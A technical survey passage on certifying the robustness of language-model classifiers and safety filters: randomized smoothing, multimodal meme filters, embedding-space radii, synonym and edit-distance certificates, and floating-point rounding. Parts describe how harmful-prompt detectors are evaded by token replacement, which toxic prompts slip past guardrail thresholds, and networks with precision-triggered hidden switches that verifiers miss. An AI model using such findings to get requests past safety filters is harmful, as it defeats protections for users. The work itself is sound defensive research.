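Chen and colleagues certify a language model that a system prompt instructs to detect harmful requests. Gaussian noise suits pixels and embeddings, but a prompt is a list of tokens, so they instead replace each token at random with some probability $\beta$, either with a mask symbol or with another token from the vocabulary. The radius is the number of tokens that an adversary can replace without changing the classifier's decision.

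With masks, the worst case takes one line. If an adversary changes $d$ tokens, a noisy copy hides the change only when all $d$ positions are masked, which has probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case, the detector misses the request in every copy where part of the change is visible. If it flagged a share $p_A$ of the copies before the change, it still flags at least

$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a detector that flags every copy, the guaranteed share is 0.1 after one change and 0.0001 after four. A majority vote needs a share above 0.5, so it could not certify even one changed token.

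Chen and colleagues get positive radii by using a much lower threshold. Their smoothed detector flags a request if more than 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. With masking, even a perfect detector then has a radius of at most four tokens at $\beta = 0.1$ and seven at $\beta = 0.25$. Random replacement has no such limit for a perfect detector, because the noisy copies can be any text of the same length, so a detector that flags every copy also flags every prompt of that length. But sampling can't prove that a detector is perfect, and once it may miss a few copies in a million, the guarantee for a large vocabulary is close to the one for masking.

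The tests used 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per request. In the first test, an adversary could replace tokens anywhere. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and $\beta = 0.1$. In the second test, the first ten tokens of the request stayed fixed, and an adversary could replace tokens in the rest of it and in padding added at the end. With $\beta = 0.25$, a detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masks. Both averages are close to the limit of seven for masks.

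The guarantee covers only requests that the detector flags. Because the threshold is low, a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm if even a tiny share of its noisy copies look harmful. The researchers chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts, so that set can't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero in the six configurations they checked. A filter that used the low threshold would also be slow. If the share of harmful-looking copies were right at the threshold, the filter would have to check about 22,000 copies, on average, to find one.

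A radius measured in changed tokens treats a swap between near-synonyms like any other replacement. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* addresses this by combining random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings, so the certificate depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move.

### Text and images together

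In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter that reads a picture and its caption. They focus on memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together.

Separate certificates for text and image don't guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose the filter flags 90% of the noisy copies and needs to flag a majority to keep its decision. A change to the text can lower the share to 60%, and an image change of size 0.3 with $\sigma = 0.5$ can lower it to 75%. Either change alone leaves a majority, but if the text change has already lowered the share to 60%, the same image change could lower it to 36%. The joint method finds the worst-case classifier for both changes at once by solving an equation with one unknown.

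An adversary in their main test can alter the image and append tokens to the caption. With 10,000 noisy copies per meme and 99% confidence, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 when the adversary could append one token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. It certified an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. These averages cover 100 memes for which at least one method had found a positive radius, so they don't describe all inputs. When the adversary could change tokens anywhere in the caption, the joint method certified only 0.33 tokens on average.

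The threshold is again 0.0046%, and it accounts for much of the image radius. For a threshold $\tau$, the Gaussian formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(0.000046)$ is about −3.91. If the filter flags exactly half of the noisy copies, the radius is zero under a majority vote but $3.91\sigma$ under this threshold. For the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a share of 0.9, it rises from 0.64 to 2.60.

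Computing the full trade-off between image and text changes took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 GPU. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii. Almost all of that time went into running the filter, and the certificate calculation took less than a second.

### Smoothing hidden vectors

The Gaussian formula also applies to a hidden vector if the noise is added there and the class is chosen by a vote over the later layers' outputs for the noisy copies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable but Fragile* with the hidden code from which an image generator produces a picture. Their radii apply to the generator and classifier together, and the classifiers were convolutional networks, so the radii don't measure the robustness of a transformer.

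The experiments used 1,000 noisy copies per input and 95% confidence. The table shows results for the standard classifier on two sets of generated pictures. Smoothed accuracy counts an input as an error if no class clearly wins, and the average radius leaves out all errors.

| $\sigma$ | Birds, smoothed accuracy | Birds, radius | Ten easy classes, smoothed accuracy | Ten easy classes, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
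| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 100% | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 100% | 0.123 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 100% | 0.246 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 100% | 0.738 |

On the bird pictures, 30 times as much noise increased the radius less than sixfold and reduced accuracy by a third. For the easy classes, the radius is about 2.46 times $\sigma$ in every row. This ratio would be expected if the classifier gave nearly all the noisy copies the same label and the sample size limited the radius, so these radii may be a poor guide to how far away the nearest change of decision is.

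### Compared with relaxation-based verifiers

| | Relaxations | Lipschitz constants | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformers in the experiments | about 9 million weights in the layers, one word changed | 195 million parameters with shifts instead of attention, 91 million with ℓ2 attention | GPT-4o |
| Perturbations | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ balls | mostly ℓ2 balls | ℓ2 balls for Gaussian noise, token counts for random replacement |
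| Work per input | seconds to many minutes | one run of the network | 1,000 to 1,000,000 runs |
| What the radius covers | the network itself | the network itself, usually of a special design | the vote over noisy copies, with a stated confidence |

Smoothing is the only one of these methods that can be applied to today's large language models, because it needs only their outputs, while the other two need the weights. A Lipschitz constant is by far the fastest to use, but the network must be designed and trained to have a small one. For an existing transformer, the product of the layer constants is usually too large to certify a useful radius.

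The norm also matters. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 for 768 numbers guarantees only that all of them can move by 0.023 at once without changing the decision. Relaxations can work with an ℓ∞ ball directly and may certify a larger change to each number.

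## What a radius around vectors says about text

Most of the certificates described so far cover balls of vectors, but people who use or attack a text classifier change words. Whether a certified ball contains any text besides the original depends on how far apart the vectors of real words are.

### The objection

A writer can replace, delete or add a word, but can't shift its vector by an arbitrary amount such as 0.05. Every replacement moves the input by at least the distance between two rows of the embedding table. If a certified ball reaches no other row, the original sentence is the only text inside it. The proof then covers infinitely many vectors but no other sentence, and running the model once already gives the decision for the original.

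The radii of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, which extend only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest token, are this small.

A harmless paraphrase can be far from the original in embedding space. Adding "honestly" at the start of a review moves every later word by one position. In a model that adds a position vector to each embedding, this changes nearly every input vector. The new review also has one more vector than the original, so the usual norms don't define a distance between them.

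Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences. Their experiments showed that small balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences of the same class.

Enlarging the ball can bring in words with the opposite meaning. Word vectors learned from context often place antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" near each other, because they occur in similar sentences. A ball around "great" that is large enough to include "excellent" also includes every other word at that distance or closer, whatever its meaning. If one of them is "terrible", the decision should change inside the ball, and a proof that it doesn't would show that the classifier makes an error.

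### How radii compare with distances between words

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) compares certified radii with distances between words. The model is a small linear state space model, not a transformer, and it classifies comments as toxic or harmless. It reads a comment one word at a time, with each word embedded as 32 numbers, and updates a hidden vector of eight numbers.

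The perturbation set allows every coordinate of every word's embedding to move by up to $\delta$. Thapliyal trained two versions of the model, one with a penalty that keeps perturbations from growing as the model processes the text and one without it. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that could be certified for each version.

| $\delta$ | With penalty | Without penalty |
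|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

Thapliyal then measured the ℓ∞ distances between the embeddings of words and their misspellings with one letter missing, and did the same for synonyms, antonyms and, as a comparison, random pairs. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance to a misspelling. The closest synonyms are about 0.001 apart, and 0.005 is in the middle of their range. The ball is therefore too small to include a typical typo at the radius where most comments pass, and three quarters of the comments fail at the radius where it begins to reach synonyms.

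The comparison gives only orders of magnitude, as Thapliyal notes. A typo changes one word, while the ball lets all the words change at once, so a radius for one word could be much larger. The certified radii may also be smaller than the true ones, because the method keeps a separate interval for each of the eight hidden numbers and does not account for how they vary together, although Thapliyal calls it exact. The score is a linear function of the embeddings, so the dual-norm formula would give the exact radius.

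Another experiment in the same paper shows that robustness in a ball around the embeddings may reveal little about robustness to word changes. It used a larger, nonlinear state space model that detects harmful prompts. A gradient attack that could move a prompt's embeddings by a total ℓ2 distance of 0.5 lowered the average score on 20 harmful prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt fell below the threshold of 0. An attacker who could replace one token at each of ten steps got 28 of 30 harmful prompts past the detector, and all 30 with access to the model's gradients. Both attacks failed on prompts wrapped in role-play templates, where the harmful signal is spread over many tokens.

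The gradient attack does not certify any radius. Even if a verifier had certified a radius of 0.5, the token attacks could still have succeeded, because the vectors of the replacement tokens can lie outside the ball.

### Small radii mark important words

A radius can be informative even if its ball contains no other word's embedding. Shi and colleagues tested whether the words with the smallest certified radii are the ones that matter most for sentiment. For each word, they computed an ℓ2 radius in a one-layer transformer and divided it by the length of the word's embedding.

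Annotators had rated phrases in SST from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so the researchers took a word's distance from the neutral rating of 2 as its importance. In each of 100 sentences, they picked the words with the smallest and largest radii. They did the same with the length of the gradient and with the distance to the nearest word that flips the decision.

| Ranking by | Importance of top word | Importance of bottom word |
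|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Nearest flip | 0.45 | 0.24 |

In ten Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest radii included "terrible", "great" and "best", while those with the largest were mostly full stops and "the".

The certified radius was much better than the gradient at finding unimportant words. Part of the difference may come from dividing the radius by the length of the embedding, since the gradient ranking used the raw gradient. The test covers only a one-layer model, for which the bounds are fairly tight. In deeper models, differences between radii may partly reflect how loose the bounds are at each position. Ranking words by sensitivity also doesn't certify that the decision stays the same when a word is replaced.

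### Certifying a list of substitutions

Replacing the ball with a list of allowed texts is a more direct reply to the objection. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which each word $w_i$ has a set of synonyms $S(w_i)$, and the perturbation set contains every sentence formed by keeping each original word or replacing it with one of its synonyms. The classifier is robust if it makes the same decision for all these sentences.

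The set is finite but can be huge. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, there are $9^{20}$ sentences, or about $10^{19}$. With linear bounds, a verifier doesn't have to try them all. In a linear lower bound on the margin that holds for all the allowed vectors, each word contributes its own term, and the worst candidate for a word is the one that makes its term smallest. If at most six words may change, the verifier finds how far each word's term can fall and adds up the six largest falls. For a single attention head with listed candidates, Ataei's method gives the exact worst case. The auto_LiRPA results for synonym replacements on SST are certificates of this kind and apply to actual sentences.

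Recent work on synonym certificates often covers other architectures. The method of Bouri and colleagues is for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that reads text word by word. It bounds the change in output $i$ by

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|,$$

where $M$ limits the slopes of the network and $T$ its curvature over all allowed inputs. They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a set of Yahoo texts, about 23 points above a method that uses only slopes. The gain can't come from this formula, however. If $M$ limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second only loosens it. The likelier source is the training, which penalizes both slopes and curvature.

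A synonym certificate also depends on its list of synonyms. Bouri and colleagues choose a word's nearest neighbors within a fixed distance in an embedding space, so their list may include antonyms. Even near-synonyms can be debatable substitutes. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline whose response to delays was "thoughtful". Replacing this word with "polite" changes a language model's classification from positive to mixed. They treat the change as a failure of robustness, but a reader might also find the second sentence less warm.

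### Insertions, deletions and typos

Replacing words from lists of synonyms leaves the length of the text unchanged. But even when the length is fixed, interval methods have trouble if any character can change at any position, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If one character may change, and it can be any character in the sentence, a box around all the resulting inputs must let each position take any value in the alphabet's range. The box can't give a useful certificate because it contains every text of that length, including those in which every character has changed.

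An early method for transformers, ARC-Tran, avoids this by counting edits. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) let the user write edit rules, each with a limit on how often it may apply. One rule might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". If each may apply once, "to the movie" can become "the movie", "to the film" or "the film", among others.

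Deleting "to" moves "the" into first place, so its input vector must combine its token vector with the position vector for first place. ARC-Tran therefore stores token and position vectors separately and adds them only after determining a word's final position.

Attention poses a harder problem, because its output depends on all the earlier words. If the verifier stores a separate range for each word's key, it forgets how many edits it has used. With the text "A B" and one allowed replacement by a lower-case letter, the separate ranges would also admit "a b". ARC-Tran instead computes attention one word at a time. Write $s_i$ for the score of word $i$ and $v_i$ for its value. The method tracks the weighted average so far, $f_i$, and the logarithm of the total weight so far, $g_i$:

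$$f_i = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\,v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\,f_{i-1}, \qquad g_i = \ln\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right),$$

starting from $f_1 = v_1$ and $g_1 = s_1$. After the last word, $f$ equals the ordinary output of attention. Each step needs only the result of the previous one, so the verifier can keep separate ranges for texts with no edits so far, one edit, and so on.

One test on SST used a one-layer, two-head transformer without layer normalization. The rules allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonym replacements. They produced few enough texts to check every one, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

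| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| With ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

For the normally trained model, the proof failed to certify 54 points of real robustness. Using the bounds in training closed most of that gap and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues left layer normalization to future work. The step-by-step formula applies to a single layer.

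The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher certify radii in this distance by computing a Lipschitz constant $G$, which limits how much one edit can change the margin. If a text has margin $m$, fewer than $m/G$ edits can't change the decision. With $G = 1$ and a margin of 2.6, for example, the decision stays the same after any two edits.

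The method covers only convolutional classifiers that read characters. The table gives results for networks with one convolutional layer, trained so that $G$ is at most 1. The exact column comes from running the network on every text within one edit.

| Texts | Accuracy | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
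| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.95% | 48.78% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 60.60% | 46.73% | 8.67% | 0.87% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 71.33% |

Trying every edit took an average of 29 seconds per AG-News text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the certificate. For a single edit, the exhaustive check is the better choice if time permits, because it is exact and works for any classifier, including transformers. But an AG-News text can have up to 85,686 neighbors one edit away, and allowing a second edit raises that number into the billions.

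Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to covering transformers. A tokenizer may split a word differently after one character changes, so a small edit can alter several tokens. Transformers that read characters directly do poorly on some classification tasks. And dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it needs only the classifier's outputs. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random tokens and certifies against insertions, deletions and replacements, while CluCERT counts replaced words.

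### Regions built from real sentences

A list can't contain every way of asking the same question. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues still use a continuous region, but they build it from a sentence and generated variations of it, converting them all to vectors and enclosing the vectors in a shape. The convex hull is the tightest convex shape, but computing it in many dimensions takes too much computation, so they use boxes and rotate them to fit the data more closely. The safeNLP benchmark contains boxes of this general kind.

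In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, these regions were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new sentences of the same class. The researchers compared volumes and attributed the improvement partly to better size and partly to better shape.

The regions can still include sentences that should get a different label. In one example from the same work, a classifier recognizes when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model rephrased such a question to ask whether the reader enjoys conversation, which changed its meaning. If the rephrased question's vector falls inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

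### A test of guardrail classifiers

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied this approach to safety filters. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text. Each finally computes a linear score, passes it through a sigmoid, and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier, collected the last hidden vectors and drew a box around them, with sides along the main directions of the data.

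The question was whether the classifier flags every vector in the box. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest score is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

The worst point takes the lower end of the range wherever the weight is positive and the upper end wherever it is negative. Checking this one corner shows whether the decision can change anywhere in the box.

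All three boxes contained vectors that the classifier doesn't flag. The researchers also grouped the prompts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster. They again found a counterexample for every model, but they report one result per model, so some of the smaller boxes may have passed.

A counterexample in a box may not correspond to any prompt. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0.5, and two toxic prompts have vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both score 2.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.92, so the classifier flags them confidently. The box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), which has a score of −1.5 and an output of 0.18. This corner is a counterexample, but neither prompt has its combination of values, and as with the unreachable hidden vectors discussed earlier, there may be no prompt that produces it. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't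 turn their counterexamples back into text.

They argue that the failures are still real, because some of the 10,000 prompts themselves score below the thresholds. One such prompt is a list of sexist remarks about wives and women drivers.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lowest output on the 10,000 prompts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Toxic test prompts flagged, out of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |

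These misses are real, but they make the box unnecessary. A single box contains all 10,000 vectors, so one missed prompt makes it fail verification, and running the classifier on the prompts had already found one. A tighter convex region wouldn't help, because a linear score over the convex hull always reaches its minimum at one of the original points. The hull therefore passes verification exactly when the classifier flags every prompt used to build it. The box only adds corners to this check, and those may not correspond to text.

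Even if a box had passed, the proof would not have covered toxic prompts outside it. The researchers built boxes from 9,900 prompts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the new prompts and the Llama box only 23%. They attribute the low figure to how widely Llama spreads its representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one direction, a new prompt has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the original 9,900. If the directions were independent, a box would contain about 86% of new prompts with 768 dimensions and 44% with Llama's 4,096.

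The GPT-2 box also contained many harmless prompts, so a proof that the classifier flagged everything in the box would have shown that it raised many false alarms.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the 10,000 vectors. A linear score turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve. If cloud $c$ has weight $\pi_c$ and its scores have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the share of the mixture above a threshold $\tau$ is

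$$\sum_c \pi_c\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\sigma_c}\right).$$

This share was 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. With thresholds lowered to catch all 100 toxic test prompts, it rose to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. It stayed at 80% for Llama, whose threshold already caught them all.

These shares, which the researchers call probabilistic certificates, are estimates of how often the classifier catches toxic prompts, and they depend on how well the clouds fit. The estimate for BERT is 55%, although it flagged 86 of 100 test prompts. The estimate's jump to 100% suggests that the fitted scores bunch near the threshold, where a small error in the fit changes the share a lot. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would give a similar figure without assuming any shape.

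### The comparison with images

For images, a small ball has a clearer meaning. Casadio and colleagues note that every point in the space is a valid image, though with 256 brightness levels the values must first be rounded and kept within range. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image go up one level, down one level or stay the same. That gives about $10^{1465}$ images, all of which look the same to a person. A proof covers all of these images, any of which an attacker could submit.

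Pixel balls still leave out most changes that matter to people, such as a different shape, style or background. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify some of these for models that place images and texts in a shared vector space. The model assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar vector. To make a picture of a gyoza dumpling "more triangular", they rotate part of its vector toward the vector of a text about a triangular gyoza. Along this path, the margin over each competitor has the form

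$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle of rotation, so the points where the decision changes have a closed form. The dumpling keeps its label for 77% of the way and then becomes a samosa. Yang and colleagues thus get an exact result for a change that people can describe in words, but the vectors along the path, like those between sentences, need not belong to any real picture.

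## Rounding errors and the soundness of a certificate

A certificate's proof treats the model as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, so a valid proof may not apply to the program that runs. The verifier may round its bound in the unsafe direction, or the model may compute a logit that differs from the one in the proof. The verifier may also have analyzed an exported copy that differs slightly from the deployed model.

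### How rounding changes a logit

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. With $p$ digits, rounding changes a number by at most a fraction $u = 2^{-p}$ of its size. A logit is a long sum of products, so these errors accumulate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound for this. If a computer adds up $n$ products $w_i h_i$, the result differs from the true sum by at most

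$$\left((1+u)^n - 1\right)\sum_i |w_i h_i|,$$

apart from a tiny term for products too small for the format. The table gives the factor in front of the sum for a vector of 768 numbers.

| Format | Significant digits (binary) | Largest relative rounding error | Factor for 768 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| float32 | 24 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
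| float16 | 11 | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |
| BF16 | 8 | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 19 |

If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, a float32 logit is off by at most 0.0046. For sums computed entirely in BF16, the bound is useless. Real errors are usually much smaller, because individual rounding errors partly cancel and hardware often adds in a wider format than it multiplies in.

The order of addition also affects the rounded result. In float32, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among parallel units, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The same model can therefore produce slightly different logits for the same text on two machines.

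### When the verifier's own bound is wrong

Ataei's conic relaxation relies on a numerical solver that stops once its answer is close to optimal. In a preliminary run on synthetic attention heads, 230 of 60,154 instances had a supposed upper bound that was up to 0.00066 below a value that the head attains. A verifier that used these numbers as bounds could wrongly certify that a decision cannot change.

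Ataei's repair uses a bound that is valid however inaccurate the solver is. A small linear problem shows how it works. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are nonnegative, with $x + 2y \le 4$ and $3x + y \le 6$, and a verifier needs an upper bound on $x + y$. The best bound comes from adding 0.4 times the first constraint to 0.2 times the second, which gives exactly $x + y \le 2.8$. These weights are called dual multipliers. Now suppose the solver returns 0.39 instead of 0.4. The weighted limits add up to only $0.39 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2.76$, which is too low. But the weighted constraints no longer add up to $x + y$ either:

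$$x + y = 0.39(x + 2y) + 0.2(3x + y) + 0.01x + 0.02y.$$

The constraints imply that neither $x$ nor $y$ can exceed 2, so the leftover terms are at most 0.06. The corrected bound is 2.82, slightly above the true maximum of 2.8. Any other nonnegative multipliers would also give a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one.

The conic relaxation also has a matrix of unknowns. Ataei bounds its leftover term by multiplying the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled leftover matrix by a known limit on the trace of the unknown matrix. This makes it safe to stop the solver early. On GPT-2, looser tolerances made the solver five times as fast, and the corrected bound was typically $2 \times 10^{-7}$ above the solver's own.

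Computing the correction also involves rounding, so Ataei adds $64 \times 2^{-53}$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the terms, an allowance described as generous for problems of this size. The ranges of the attention scores, computed beforehand, have a similar margin. The bounds are very likely correct, but a strict proof would need to track every rounding step, as interval arithmetic does.

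Rounding can make the computed radius too large even for a linear classifier, whose radius has an exact formula. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) computed the ℓ2 radius for random linear classifiers, then searched just inside it for perturbations that changed the decision. For inputs with up to 100 coordinates, they found one for about half the classifiers when they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating point, and for about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length.

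Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a general solution, because a safe deduction has to scale with the numbers in the calculation. In one extreme example, the computed radius exceeded $10^{16}$ and was off by about 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead replaced each number with an interval, rounded lower ends down and upper ends up, and reported the lower end of the final interval as the radius. None of their attacks on the random classifiers succeeded after this change.

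### Verified networks that misclassify

The published attacks on verified networks mostly concern small image classifiers, not transformers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened test images until a complete verifier could only just certify them. They then made tiny random changes to the worst image the verifier had found within the permitted distance, so that rounding error might change the classifier's decision.

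Researchers tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the network's decision even though the verifier had ruled this out. Of these cases, 32 occurred with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, and 8 with the least vulnerable implementation. A certificate that holds for one implementation may therefore fail for another with identical weights.

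The looser verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones, so its looseness happened to prevent false certificates. Jia and Rinard could still make it issue one with a specially built network.

Murray examined whether the looseness of certificates based on Lipschitz constants is enough to protect them from rounding errors. The certifier in these tests used exact arithmetic, so only the network's execution involved rounding. Murray found false certificates for float32 networks, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. For the same networks in float16, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally use, attacks on the ordinary float32 networks found no false certificates.

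Murray got a different result after altering the weights to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output. In real arithmetic, this leaves the network almost unchanged, but float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the neurons' values. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently.

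In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier with a hidden switch triggered by numerical precision. In one version, a neuron computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This value determines whether the rest of the network classifies normally. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

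Another version's output depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, its accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including several based on CROWN. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of three order switches, although none of the tested computing environments triggered that order switch. The researchers call a verifier practically sound only if it covers every output the deployed program can produce. They argue that this will require strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a known, fixed order of operations.

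Murray's 2026 method doesn't need a fixed order of summation, because its error bound on a sum of products holds for any order. For the neuron that adds and subtracts $2^{24}$, it bounds the error at about 6 in float32, which is more than enough to show that the output of 0 or 1 can't be trusted. The method still depends on the number format and assumes standard rounding after each operation. It covers dense networks with activations that add no rounding error, such as ReLU, which excludes softmax and GELU.

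### Rounding inside transformers

For transformers, researchers have analyzed the size of rounding errors more than their effect on certificates. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive worst-case error bounds for a left-to-right transformer without bias terms. The bounds suggest that the error depends on the size of the weights and how quickly the residual stream grows with depth. The analysis allows different precisions for storing numbers, adding products, updating the residual stream and evaluating functions such as softmax.

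Softmax programs usually subtract the largest score from every score first, so that the exponentials don't overflow. The subtraction doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, but Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that in floating point it makes the calculation at most four times as sensitive to small errors. A verifier would still have to compare the accumulated error with the margin for every vector in the perturbation set.

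The effect of a rounding error also depends on where it occurs in the model. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) introduced rounding errors at different points in a small GPT-2 and measured their effects on about 51 million logits. In one test with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, the random part of the error added 0.083 to the model's loss when it entered in a feed-forward layer and about fifty times as much at the readout. These are averages at very low precision, so they don't bound the error of any particular logit.

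### How much margin to hold back

If every computed logit is within $e$ of its real-number value, a margin can be off by $2e$. A certificate that starts from a margin measured by running the model has to allow for this error twice, once at the original vector and once at the perturbed one. Write $\hat m_t$ for the computed margin over competitor $t$ and $w_t$ for its difference vector. For a linear readout and a perturbation $\eta$,

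$$\hat m_t(r + \eta) \;\ge\; \hat m_t(r) - \|w_t\|_*\|\eta\| - 4e.$$

The decision therefore can't change within a distance of

$$\rho = \min_t \frac{\hat m_t(r) - 4e}{\|w_t\|_*}.$$

If the verifier computes the original margin exactly, it needs to allow only $2e$ for rounding error. Murray's certificate has the same structure, but it uses a Lipschitz constant instead of the dual norm and has separate error bounds for the original input and for the whole ball.

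The earlier example with two competitors shows the effect on the ℓ∞ radius. Competitor A has a margin of 0.7 and a dual norm of 3.5, and competitor B has a margin of 1.2 and a dual norm of 8.

| Error per logit | Margin held back | Radius for A | Radius for B | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
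| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| 0.175 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |

At an error of 0.10, competitor A determines the certified radius instead of B. The allowance is the same for both competitors, but it reduces the radius more for the one with the smaller dual norm. At an error of 0.175, the allowance equals A's whole margin, and the verifier can't certify any radius.

The value of $e$ has to hold for every vector in the ball and every way the deployed program may run. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports a typical logit shift of 0.026, which would be an unsafe choice for $e$ because some logits move further. But an error that moves all logits by the same amount cancels in the margin, so $4e$ can be more than necessary.

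### Checking the exported model

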